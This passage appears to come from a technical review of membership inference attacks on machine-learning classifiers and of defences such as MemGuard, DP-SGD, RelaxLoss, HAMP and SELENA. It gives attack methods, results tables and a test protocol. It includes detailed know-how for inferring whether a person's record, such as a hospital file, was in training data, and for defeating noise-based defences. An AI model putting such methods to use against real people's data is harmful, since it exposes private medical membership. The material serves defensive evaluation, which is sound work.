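Ordinary entropy has an obvious defect for this purpose. The vector (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) has the same low entropy whether the first class is right or wrong, although an overfitted model is almost never wrong about a member. If q is the probability of the correct class, the modified entropy is

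−(1 − q) log q − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other classes. For the vector above, it is 0.007 if the first class is correct and 5.5 if the second is.

The attacker uses a shadow model to learn a separate cut-off for each class, since a model may be more confident about some classes than others. On Texas classifiers, this was one to four points more accurate than using one cut-off for all classes.

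| Attack | Location, undefended | Location, MemGuard | Texas, undefended | Texas, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack in the original tests | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Correctness | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the correct class | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Entropy | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Modified entropy | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 74.0% |

MemGuard cut the accuracy of the best available attack by 12 points on Location and five on Texas, and cut the entropy attack's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing. But the three attacks that use the correct class all ended up within half a point of each other, at the accuracy of the correctness attack. The noise had removed almost all the information that the confidences added, but not what the predicted label reveals about membership.

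This happens because the defence classifier takes only the confidence vector as input, not the correct class, so noise that defeats it needn't hide whether the model got the record right. The noise also can't change the predicted label, which preserves that signal. If the model is right, the correct class keeps the highest probability after the noise is added. Otherwise some other class stays above it, so its probability can't exceed 0.5. A cut-off on the correct class's probability can therefore still separate many of the model's correct predictions from its mistakes, and the model makes almost no mistakes on members.

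Song and Mittal think the original tests missed this because the adaptive attacks were too weak. Rounding does little against large noise. In the worked example, MemGuard moved the top probability from 0.88 to 0.57, and rounding only turns these into 0.9 and 0.6. Adversarial training generalises poorly, so the hardened classifier still makes mistakes on altered vectors it hasn't seen. They also write that neither adaptive attacker knew the exact noise algorithm, but Jia and colleagues describe the adversarially trained attacker as running Phase I. A more likely explanation is that neither adaptive attacker used the record's class. The attacker with inside knowledge did use it but hadn't adapted to the noise, so no attack in the original tests did both.

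The correctness attack requires the attacker to know the correct class. Somebody who has obtained a Texas hospital record may well know the main procedure too. In the cancer example, the attacker has a person's measurements but may not know how that person responded to the drug. Such an attacker can't check whether the prediction is right and has to use something like the entropy attack, which MemGuard defends against much better. The owner should decide which kind of attacker to expect before relying on either the 50% or the 74%.

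### Attacks that need only the label

An attacker can get more out of a label than whether it is right. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use a record's distance from the boundary between classes as a substitute for the confidence. The substitution is exact for a simple model with two classes, whose confidence in the first class is σ(w·x + b). Here x is the input, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the sigmoid function. The distance from x to the boundary is

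(w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence) / ‖w‖

Since ‖w‖ is the same for every record, the distance carries exactly the same information as the confidence. An owner gains nothing by hiding or distorting the confidence if the attacker can measure the distance. For deep networks the relationship is only approximate, so experiments are needed to find out whether the attack works.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimate the distance in several ways. The most precise method starts with an input from a different class and moves it along the boundary, query by query, until it is as close to the record as possible. Another method needs fewer queries. It makes many noisy copies of the record, or copies with some yes-or-no features flipped, and counts how many keep the label. For images, the attacker can also rotate the picture or shift it by a few pixels. This works especially well on models trained on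 rotated or shifted pictures, because they have also learned to recognise the altered copies of their training images. In each case the attacker chooses the cut-off with a shadow model and treats a misclassified record as having distance zero.

The version of MemGuard tested was stronger than the real one because it could change the confidence vector in any way that kept the label. It reduced the confidence-based attack to guessing but did nothing against the label-only attack. The figures below are for the method with noisy copies, using 10,000 queries per record.

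| Dataset | Correctness attack | Confidence-based attack, undefended | Confidence-based attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

A better search in Phase I couldn't fix this. An attack that uses only the predicted labels gets the same labels with or without MemGuard, even for the noisy and shifted copies, so its accuracy is a lower bound on the leak at any distortion budget. The same bound applies to a model that returns no confidence scores.

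An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries to match the best confidence-based attack. On models trained with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, following the boundary took about 2,500 queries per record. With fewer than 300 queries, counting noisy copies was the best label-only method, and even with fewer than 100, label-only attacks beat the correctness attack by four points. At the commercial prices that Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents. Limiting queries per user probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who can open many accounts.

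They also suggest using the correctness attack to check other results. If a confidence-based attack does much worse than the correctness attack, the defence has only hidden the signal from that confidence-based attack. MemGuard's original results clearly fail this check. On Texas, the confidence-based attack reached 50% and the correctness attack 74%.

### What average accuracy hides

All the attack results so far are averages, which can't tell a particular patient how exposed they are. Song and Mittal therefore calculate a privacy risk score for each record, which is the probability that it is a member given the model's answer:

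r = P(answer | member) / (P(answer | member) + P(answer | non-member))

They estimate both probabilities from a shadow model, using the modified entropy in place of the full answer. An attacker who wants to be sure can then flag only the records with high scores. The table shows what this attacker would achieve on Texas.

| Lowest score flagged | Undefended: members flagged | Undefended: precision | MemGuard: members flagged | MemGuard: precision |
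|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66.1% | 77.0% | 43.7% | 77.0% |
| 0.9 | 29.1% | 83.4% | 7.6% | 84.5% |
| 1.0 | 21.2% | 85.4% | 1.4% | 88.2% |

MemGuard looks better here than it did on average accuracy. At a precision of about 84%, the attacker can identify 8% of the members instead of 29%. But the members who remain exposed are no harder to identify with confidence than before. The 1.4% in the bottom row is about 140 patients out of 10,000 training records. On a balanced set, that row's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.19%, so they also give a rough idea of how MemGuard performs at a low false-positive rate. The attack used is simple, with a single number per answer, and a stronger one might find more members.

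Forough and Haddadi tested MemGuard against a version of LiRA when they compared it with their own defence, DynaNoise. With a distortion budget of 0.5, MemGuard reduced the attack's average success from 61.0% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-10, a set of more varied photographs in ten classes, success stayed at 57.2%. Across six attacks and three datasets, MemGuard never lowered an attack's success by as much as four percentage points.

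These results are far from those of the original tests, where the attacks did no better than guessing. One reason may be that the models leaked less to begin with. Forough and Haddadi suggest this for their third dataset, of short texts, where the answers for members and non-members are so similar that MemGuard has little difference to hide. Their version of LiRA is also weak. It uses five shadow models, which the attacker trains without MemGuard, and it pools the losses of all records instead of fitting a separate curve for each record, which is what makes LiRA effective. The 58.9% is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, and because it is an average, it doesn't show the risk to the most exposed records.

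Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can fail to show that one person's data is exposed if the tester computes it over the whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. With N records in the test, no attack can have a true-positive rate more than 1/N above its false-positive rate, so the defence looks better as the dataset grows, even though it never protects that person.

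Real models show a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues took 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the images, and measured how well LiRA did on each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack caught about 4% of members overall, but when the most vulnerable image was a member, the attack caught it 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

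Training 20,000 models to test a defence is impractical, but Aerni and colleagues closely approximate the result with 64 by using canaries, which are records designed to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones. They give 500 images random wrong labels, include each in the training data of half the models, and measure the attack's success on these images alone. Testing the 500 most vulnerable real images instead would have given a true-positive rate of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few.

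The experiments excluded MemGuard because others had already circumvented it. Of the five defences tested, HAMP is the closest to MemGuard. It changes the training and also replaces the confidences in each answer with random ones, keeping the classes in the same order. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified only 2.1% of the training members of a model protected by HAMP. A label-only attack that used 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image identified almost three times as many. On mislabelled canaries, the share identified was between about 30% and 70% for HAMP and two other defences.

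MemGuard would probably do badly on such records too. Suppose a patient's file contains the wrong diagnosis. A model trained on the file may well memorise and repeat the mistake, whereas a model trained without the file will usually predict something else. An attacker who has the file can often tell the two models apart from a single predicted label, and MemGuard doesn't change that label.

### How serious the threat is

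There is a good argument that all this matters less than it seems. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, propose conditions that an attack should meet before anyone treats it as a real threat. Four of them concern the attack and its target:

- The target model is not overfitted, which they define as a gap of at most 10 points between its accuracy on training data and on new data.
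- The target model is good enough to deploy, with accuracy within 5% of the best published.
- The attack has a precision of at least 95% when only 10% of the candidates are members.
- The attack doesn't require as much computation as training the target model did.

One study examined 13 published attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations met the precision condition. Of the 37 that reported enough to judge overfitting, 10 met the overfitting condition. No attack met all four conditions at once.

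The models in MemGuard's tests are far from meeting the first condition, with gaps of 27 to 48 points between training and test accuracy. This weakens the case both for and against MemGuard. On a model with a 10-point gap, the correctness attack would be only 55% accurate.

The precision condition makes the 74.2% on Texas look less alarming too. If p is the share of candidates who are members, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

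precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The correctness attack flags nearly every member, but it also flags the 52% of non-members whom the model classifies correctly. With p at 10%, its precision is about 18%, so most of the people it flags are not members. Even the strictest setting of the risk score would have a precision of only about 45% against MemGuard. At the same p, an attack needs a true-positive rate at least 171 times its false-positive rate to reach 95% precision.

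Jebreel and colleagues add a fifth condition, on the training data. They argue that an attacker can be certain about someone's hidden attribute only if the training data covers the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else. But if the data covers the whole population, everyone is a member, so there is no membership to infer.

This argument is less convincing for the most sensitive data. In the cancer example, everybody in the training data has the disease, so an attacker who detects membership learns the diagnosis without having to infer any other attribute. The review acknowledges such datasets but still calls for full coverage. Matching the wrong person is also less of a concern when records are as detailed as the Texas ones.

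The review's condition on computing effort is poorly suited to small devices. It rates the effort as high for any attack that needs two or more extra models, regardless of their size. But a network small enough for a microcontroller is often quick to train, and an attacker with an ordinary computer may be able to train hundreds. LiRA, which the review considers too computationally demanding for most realistic scenarios, met the precision condition on four of the five datasets.

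The review's case is strongest for a model that generalises well and was trained on ordinary data. The threat is more realistic for a small, overfitted medical model, but the labels also leak most there, so MemGuard leaves the largest part of the problem unsolved.

### A test protocol

An owner who can retrain the target model a few dozen times can run a much better test than the original one.

1. Compute the accuracy of the correctness attack from the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. If another attack on the defended model does much worse, improve that attack before drawing any conclusion from it.

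2. Add canaries with wrong labels, and include each one in a random half of the training runs. With 500 canaries and 64 runs, the test yields 16,000 verdicts on non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 mistakes. On a dataset as small as Location, 500 canaries would swamp the real records, and it is better to use fewer canaries and more runs.

3. Assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except any secret value in the hash. The attacker should train a defence classifier for each shadow model, run both phases with the same budget, and choose every cut-off using the altered answers. The attacker should also be free to query near-copies of a record, which can draw new random numbers and so defeat one-time randomness.

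4. Use several kinds of attack: confidence in the correct class and modified entropy, both with a cut-off for each class; LiRA; and a label-only attack, first with about 20 altered copies of each record and then with at least several hundred. LiRA needs some adjustment, because it fits normal curves and MemGuard's answers fall into two groups, the true and the altered. A histogram for each record would suit them better, if there are enough shadow models to fill it. If real attackers are unlikely to know the correct class, repeat the attacks with the predicted class in its place.

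5. Report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, separately for canaries and ordinary records, and convert it to precision using a realistic share of members. Do this for the undefended model, for the model with MemGuard, and for a version that returns only labels. Any extra success against MemGuard compared with the label-only version comes from what the altered confidences still reveal.

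## How defences built into training compare

MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores but leaves its predicted labels unchanged, so it does not hinder attacks that use only the labels. Training-time defences change what the model learns and can weaken these attacks too, but the owner has to retrain the model, which usually loses some accuracy.

### Limiting what one record can teach

Training normally processes the data in small batches. For each batch, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss for every record, averages the gradients and moves the model's weights a short step against the average. A single mislabelled or unusual record can have a gradient large enough to move the weights a long way.

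DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes this step in two ways. It shortens every gradient longer than a fixed length C, the clipping norm, to exactly that length, and it adds random noise to the sum. If gᵢ is the gradient for record i, B the batch size, τ the step size and θ the weights, the update is

θ ← θ − (τ/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

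The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σC in every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping ensures that no record adds more than C to the sum, and the noise obscures whether any given record added anything. Each step still leaks a little information, so an accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all of training.

The result is a pair of numbers, ε and δ. (This ε has nothing to do with MemGuard's distortion budget.) Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes. The training procedure M must satisfy

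Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure, typically around 0.00001.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of trained models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" for one particular record. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate for that record, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

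TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) notes that this is a worst-case guarantee for every dataset and record. It also covers every kind of attack, including label-only attacks and attacks by someone with a copy of the weights, because the training data can reach the attacker only through the trained model.

If δ is ignored, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 5.5% of members when ε = 4. If 10% of the candidates are members, its precision can't exceed 86%. When ε is 7 or above, the limit on the share of members caught reaches 100%, so the formula guarantees no protection at that false-positive rate.

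The usual objection to differentially private training is that it lowers accuracy. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, trained classifiers with ε = 4. Accuracy on new records fell from 83.2% to 56.0% for shopping records in 100 classes, and from 52.3% to 39.1% for Texas hospital stays. Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, found an average loss of 24 percentage points on shopping, hospital and location records. The worst result was on the location records, where accuracy fell from 57.4% to 28.0%. They left out their two image datasets because the drop was so large. These losses depend on the implementation and how well it was tuned, so the loss at ε = 4 can vary.

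An owner can also use DP-SGD with much weaker settings. In Chen and Pattabiraman's tests on shopping records, attacks on the undefended model identified 14.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Clipping at C = 10 without noise reduced this to 3.9% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Clipping at C = 1, again without noise, reduced it to 0.7% and lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.5 reduced it to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. Clipping alone gives no formal guarantee, and the setting with noise has an ε of 62.5, which is too large for the bound to be meaningful. The protection at all these settings is therefore empirical, as it is with MemGuard.

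Aerni and colleagues think other defences should be judged against a well-tuned DP-SGD that keeps accuracy high but has a vacuous privacy guarantee. In their five case studies, no empirical defence could compete with it. A likely reason is that clipping has the most effect on records with the largest gradients, which tend to be the mislabelled and unusual records that are easiest to identify.

### Training against an attack model

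Adversarial regularisation applies the idea behind MemGuard's defence classifier during training. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, train the classifier f together with an attack model h, which takes a record's class and confidence vector and estimates the probability that the record is a member. The two have opposite objectives:

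min over f of [ L(f) + λ · max over h of G(f, h) ]

G(f, h) = ½ · (average of log h over members) + ½ · (average of log(1 − h) over reference records)

L is the ordinary classification loss, G is the gain of the attack model h, and λ sets the weight of privacy relative to accuracy. The reference records come from the same population as the training data but are not in it. The algorithm repeatedly updates h a few times to increase G, then updates the classifier f once to reduce the classification loss plus λ · log h on a batch of training records. If the defence succeeds completely, h can do no better than answer 0.5 for every record.

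With λ = 3, the attack's accuracy on the shopping model fell from 67.6% to 51.8%, and the model's accuracy on new records fell from 80.1% to 76.5%. Raising λ to 10 reduced the attack's accuracy to 50.6% but lowered the model's accuracy by another six points. Across four models, accuracy fell by between one and four points at the chosen settings.

The defence also needs many reference records. The attack was 51.6% accurate with 20,000 of them, as many as in the training set, and 59.2% accurate with 1,000. An owner with little data might prefer to use those records for training.

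Later tests of adversarial regularisation were less favourable. Nasr and colleagues reported an attack accuracy of 51.0% on Texas, but Tang and colleagues reached 60.5% with a wider range of attacks, on a model that had lost almost seven points of accuracy. They also cite Song and Mittal's finding that adversarial regularisation is no better than early stopping, which ends training before the model has overfitted badly.

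Adversarial regularisation does more than mask confidence scores, although Choquette-Choo and colleagues group it with MemGuard as a confidence-masking defence. In Tang and colleagues' tests on shopping records, it cut the accuracy of the best label-only attack from 65.8% to 57.4%, whereas MemGuard left it at 65.8%.

### Making the model less confident

RelaxLoss, HAMP and NeuGuard do not need an attack model. Each is designed to stop the classifier from becoming much more confident about its training records than about new ones.

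Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), in *RelaxLoss*, start from a theoretical result that, under mild assumptions, the best possible attack needs only the loss on the record. Ordinary training drives the loss on training records towards zero, a level that new records don't reach. RelaxLoss aims for a higher target α. What happens to a batch depends on its average loss L:

- If L is at least α, the algorithm takes a normal step downhill, θ ← θ − τ∇L.
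- If L is below α in an even-numbered pass over the data, it takes a step uphill, θ ← θ + τ∇L.
- If L is below α in an odd-numbered pass, it flattens the wrong answers.

Flattening protects the accuracy of the predicted labels. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the correct class, so a single wrong class at 40% would cause an error. The algorithm therefore trains the model to keep the correct class at its current probability p and to divide the rest equally among the other classes, giving each (1 − p)/(n − 1), where n is the number of classes. With ten classes, each wrong class in this example would get about 7%.

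The uphill steps also spread out the losses on training records, so they overlap more with the losses on new records. On CIFAR-10, the probability that a loss attack ranks a random member above a random non-member fell from 0.84 to 0.67 with α = 0.5, and to 0.57 with α = 1. With α chosen to avoid any loss of accuracy, the defended models were at least as accurate as the undefended ones, and one CIFAR-10 model improved from 70.5% to 73.8%.

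Chen and colleagues then let the attacker train shadow models with the same defence. The best such attack was 56.0% accurate on that CIFAR-10 model, but 84.2% accurate on one CIFAR-100 model, compared with 97.5% without the defence. They did not test label-only attacks because they considered these strictly weaker than attacks that use the whole confidence vector. As MemGuard shows, this is not always true once a defence has changed the confidences.

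HAMP, the defence that Chen and Pattabiraman propose, changes the labels that the model learns from. A normal training label gives the correct class a probability of 1, which rewards extreme confidence. HAMP uses soft labels y′, which give the correct class a lower probability and divide the rest equally. Their entropy must be at least γ times the maximum, log n. With ten classes and γ = 0.95, the correct class gets about 27% and each of the others about 8%. A second term rewards uncertain answers, so the loss for a confidence vector s is

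Σᵢ y′ᵢ log(y′ᵢ / sᵢ) − w · H(s)

where H is entropy and w is the weight of the second term. Milder softening can backfire. Label smoothing, a standard method of improving accuracy by moving a little probability to the wrong classes, raised the share of Texas members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 3.9% to 5.6%.

HAMP also alters every answer. The model classifies a randomly generated input, and HAMP rearranges the resulting probabilities to match the order of the classes in the true answer. If the drug-response model's true answer is (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and a random input gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the user receives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Forough and Haddadi include HAMP among the defences that an attacker may defeat by averaging repeated answers. But only the order of the classes in the output depends on the record, so averaging answers to the same query can't reveal anything else about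 it.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested the parts of HAMP separately on shopping records, which allows a direct comparison between changing the model's answers and changing its training. Attacks identified 14.4% of the undefended model's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Changing the answers alone reduced this to 8.5%, changing the training alone to 1.9%, and doing both to 0.4%. Accuracy did not fall in any of these cases.

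Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuGuard*, add two penalties to the classification loss L:

L + a · L_boc + b · L_var

L_var is the average squared distance between a record's confidence vector and the mean vector for its class, so it discourages unusually confident answers. L_boc splits the outputs of each layer into two halves and penalises the squared difference between their sums, to prevent a few large values from dominating the result. The constants a and b set the strength of the penalties.

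On CIFAR-10, NeuGuard reduced the model's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. It reduced the accuracy of an attack based on the model's confidence in the correct class from 72.3% to 60.4%, compared with 64.8% under MemGuard. Xu and colleagues also report that the accuracy of a label-only attack fell from 69.2% to 55.3%. However, the correctness attack, which needs just one query, was right 58.9% of the time, so the 55.3% figure understates what the labels reveal.

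NeuGuard and HAMP make the confidence scores much less useful to honest users. The losses on NeuGuard's CIFAR-10 model all lay between 1.9 and 2.5, so the correct class got a probability between 8% and 15%. An even split across the ten classes would give it 10%. A doctor could still use such an answer to rank the classes, but couldn't get a meaningful probability from it.

Membership can still leak from a model with low confidence, because an attacker who knows about the defence can move the cut-off. Protection depends on how far the confidence values for members and non-members overlap. HAMP narrowed the difference between them. On shopping records, the average entropy was 0.389 for members and 0.576 for non-members without HAMP, and 4.485 and 4.490 with it.

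### Keeping a record out of its own answer

SELENA, a method from Tang and colleagues, answers queries about a record using only models that didn't train on it. The owner randomly excludes each training record from 10 of 25 sub-models, so each sub-model trains on about 60% of the data. For a query about a training record, the system averages the answers of the 10 sub-models that didn't train on it. For any other record, it uses the 10 sub-models assigned to a randomly chosen training record.

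Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sends only the record itself, once, can do no better than guess against this ensemble. But an attacker can succeed by changing the record slightly, because the system then no longer matches it to the original and may use sub-models that trained on the original. Repeating the query also works, because a training record always gets the same answer while the answers for other records vary.

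SELENA therefore never gives users access to the ensemble. The owner queries it once with each training record, uses the outputs as soft labels to train a single new model, and deletes the sub-models. The new model handles each query in a single pass, like an ordinary classifier. A record can still influence the new model, because sub-models trained on that record help to label similar ones. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover attacks that use several queries, and that similar records with different labels can cause problems.

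They also designed attacks against SELENA itself, in which the attacker uses known members to build another ensemble and estimate the soft labels. The table includes these attacks, but for DP-SGD it covers only attacks that query the record once.

| Defence | Shopping: accuracy | Shopping: best attack | Texas: accuracy | Texas: best attack | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
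| None | 83.2% | 67.3% | 52.3% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| MemGuard | 83.2% | 65.8% | 52.3% | 64.7% | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 78.5% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| SELENA | 79.3% | 54.3% | 52.6% | 55.1% | 74.6% | 58.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 56.0% | 52.8% | 39.1% | 53.8% | – | – |

SELENA protects almost as well as DP-SGD here and loses far less accuracy. Early stopping does worse than SELENA. An ordinary model stopped when it was as easy to attack as the SELENA model was 8 to 13 points less accurate.

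### What the head-to-head tests are worth

Forough and Haddadi compared five existing defences with their own method, DynaNoise, which adds more noise to confident answers than to uncertain ones. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The last column shows the highest success rate among six attacks, including LiRA.

| Defence | Model accuracy | LiRA | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
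| None | 78.8% | 61.0% | 63.9% |
| MemGuard | 78.8% | 58.9% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 75.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| RelaxLoss | 78.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| SELENA | 76.7% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| HAMP | 74.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DynaNoise | 78.1% | 53.4% | 53.4% |

HAMP's apparent success against every attack is suspect. All six attacks scored exactly 50.00%, which is what an attack scores on a balanced set if it gives the same verdict for every record. One attack labels a record a member when the top confidence is above 0.9, and confidence under HAMP rarely gets that high. The attackers also trained their shadow models without the defence, so the attacks learned to recognise a kind of answer that HAMP never gives. In Chen and Pattabiraman's tests, the CIFAR-10 model with HAMP was 95.9% accurate on training images and 86.3% on new ones, so the correctness attack alone would be right about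 55% of the time. The same problem probably makes DynaNoise look more effective than it is, because it also lowers confidence.

Forough and Haddadi rank the defences by a score they devised, which is the average fall in attack success minus the fall in model accuracy. DynaNoise comes first on CIFAR-10 with 0.104, and MemGuard comes last with 0.010. However, MemGuard's score should be 0.021 according to the attack results, and HAMP's should be 0.076 instead of 0.067, which would put HAMP ahead of SELENA at 0.073.

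The formula is also a poor guide for most owners. It weights a point of accuracy and a point of attack success equally, although a hospital might value them very differently. It leaves out label-only attacks, which DynaNoise does not protect against.

The effect on accuracy varies widely with the data. On ImageNet-10, HAMP reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 65.9%, SELENA to 68.0% and RelaxLoss to 76.5%. On SST-2, a dataset of short texts, HAMP raised accuracy from 86.4% to 89.0% and SELENA to 88.1%, but adversarial regularisation reduced it to 70.9%.

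Tuning probably matters as well. HAMP lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points in these tests, but by only 0.4 points when Chen and Pattabiraman tested it. They searched for the best settings on each dataset, while Forough and Haddadi used fixed ones. The two teams also used different networks.

Chen and Pattabiraman made a stricter comparison by letting the attacker imitate each defence when training shadow models for LiRA, and by measuring the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Across five datasets, this share averaged 13.5% with no defence, 6.7% with MemGuard, 1.7% with adversarial regularisation, 1.1% with SELENA and 0.8% with HAMP. DP-SGD with ε = 4 had the lowest figure, 0.4%, on the three datasets where they used it.

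Even these averages may understate the risk to the most exposed people. Aerni and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations of empirical defences missed the leakage from the most vulnerable records and underestimated leakage by a factor of about ten. HAMP did remain effective in one harder test, in which Chen and Pattabiraman let the attacker add eight mislabelled copies of each target image to the training data. The share of targets the attacker identified rose to 52.4% on the undefended model but was only 0.3% with HAMP.

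In almost all these papers, including those on MemGuard, RelaxLoss, NeuGuard, SELENA, HAMP and DynaNoise, the defence that performs best is the one the researchers invented themselves. Aerni and colleagues tested other people's defences, which makes their preference for tuned DP-SGD more persuasive than another favourable result from a new method's inventors.

### The case for leaving the model alone

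Jia and colleagues object that training-time defences change a model's answers in ways that can't be predicted. MemGuard needs no retraining. It also guarantees that predicted labels never change and that the average distortion of the confidence vector stays within a budget, and no training-time defence can guarantee either. Jia and colleagues also report that, for the same average distortion, MemGuard reduced attack accuracy by more than the training-time defences they tested.

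The design of that comparison favours MemGuard. It measures harm by how much a defence changes the undefended model's answers, but an overfitted model's confidences are often too high. A training-time defence that corrects them would count as harmful, even if the new probabilities were more accurate. The comparison also used only the weak attacks from MemGuard's original tests.

MemGuard doesn't remove anything the model has memorised. Xu and colleagues explain that altering the scores doesn't move the boundaries between classes, so members remain further from them than non-members. Training can reduce this difference. On CIFAR-100, Chen and Pattabiraman measured how much they had to perturb an image to change its label. On the undefended model, the average was 0.342 for members and 0.226 for non-members. With HAMP, the averages were 0.289 and 0.234, so the gap shrank by about half. MemGuard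 also gives no protection against an attacker who has the model's weights, because they can run the model without the noise.

The next table compares the defences on the five criteria that matter most to an owner. The accuracy ranges are in percentage points and cover the experiments described above, but are not directly comparable because the datasets and settings differ.

| Defence | Formal privacy guarantee | Change in accuracy on new records | Weakens label-only attacks | Retraining | When the computation falls |
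|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGuard | No | None | No | No | Every query |
| DP-SGD | Yes, if ε is small | −13 to −29 at ε = 4; −14 to almost none at weaker settings | Yes | Yes | Training |
| Adversarial regularisation | No | −15 to −1 | Partly | Yes | Training |
| RelaxLoss | No | −3 to +3 | Probably, by reducing overfitting | Yes | Training |
| SELENA | Only against simple attacks | −12 to +2 | Yes | Yes | Training |
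| HAMP | No | −14 to +3 | Partly | Yes | Training and every query |
| NeuGuard | No | −3 to −1 | Yes | Yes | Training, plus some at every query for image models |

The defences differ greatly in how much computation they add to training. RelaxLoss adds almost none. SELENA trains 25 sub-models, each on 60% of the data, which takes about as much computation as 15 ordinary training runs, and its final model adds at least one more. Tang and colleagues measured 29.6 hours for CIFAR-100 on one graphics processor, against 1.8 hours for the undefended model. Training the sub-models in parallel cut the time to 3 hours. Forough and Haddadi report only 2.6 times the normal amount for SELENA's training, which is hard to explain with 25 sub-models unless most of them ran in parallel.

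MemGuard avoids retraining the model, but this is less of an advantage for an owner who no longer has the training data, because MemGuard's defence classifier must be trained on records known to be in that data. Such an owner would have to use a simpler defence, such as DynaNoise, which needs only the model's output.

An owner who can retrain a model may still want to alter its outputs, since HAMP's output step added protection to a model already trained for privacy. But that step did not hide the predicted labels, so any protection against label-only attacks had to come from the training.

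## How to count the extra computation per query

MemGuard doesn't require retraining the model, but it searches for new noise at every query. The usual unit for this computation is the multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), one multiplication and one addition. By the count below, protecting one answer from a 10-class model takes at least 26 million MACs. Many small models need far fewer to classify the record. Researchers have measured slowdowns of 100 to 900 times on graphics processors, but arithmetic probably accounts for little of that time, so the ratios are a poor guide to other hardware.

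### Counting one search

A fully connected layer with m inputs and n outputs takes m × n MACs, one for each weight. The standard defence classifier has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons and a single output. With 10 classes, one pass through it takes

10 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 1 = 43,584 MACs

Three quarters of this comes from the connection between the first two hidden layers.

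Each step of the search also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input. Computing it means going back through the same layers with one MAC per weight, as in the forward pass, so one step takes 2 × 43,584 = 87,168 MACs. Training a network takes about three forward passes' worth of computation per record because it also needs a gradient for every weight, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed. The softmax function, the distortion and the normalisation add ten exponentials and roughly a hundred simpler operations, which is too little to matter here.

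In the pseudocode by Jia and colleagues, the search normally ends with a failing round of 299 steps, which alone takes

299 × 87,168 ≈ 26.1 million MACs

Successful rounds add to this. The 327 steps of the worked example would take 28.5 million MACs for a 10-class model with the standard classifier.

MemGuard has to do this work even when it returns the true vector, because it must find the distortion d before it can compute the probability p. The exceptions are records that start at exactly g = 0.5 and those that trigger the endless loop in the printed pseudocode. If the programmer stops that loop after ten rounds of one step each, such a record becomes one of those that need the least computation.

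The figure of 26 million MACs is an estimate from the pseudocode, and real implementations may need more. It assumes that the program runs the classifier forward once per step and uses the result for both the stopping check and the gradient. A program that makes a separate call for each needs three passes per step, or 39 million MACs in the failing round. Taken literally, the pseudocode also recomputes the original vector's score at every check, which brings the total to 52 million.

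The extra computation also depends on the size of the defence classifier. By the same count, the version with two hidden layers takes 21 million MACs per query and the one with four takes 106 million. The number of layers made little difference to the protection, so the largest version seems to waste computation.

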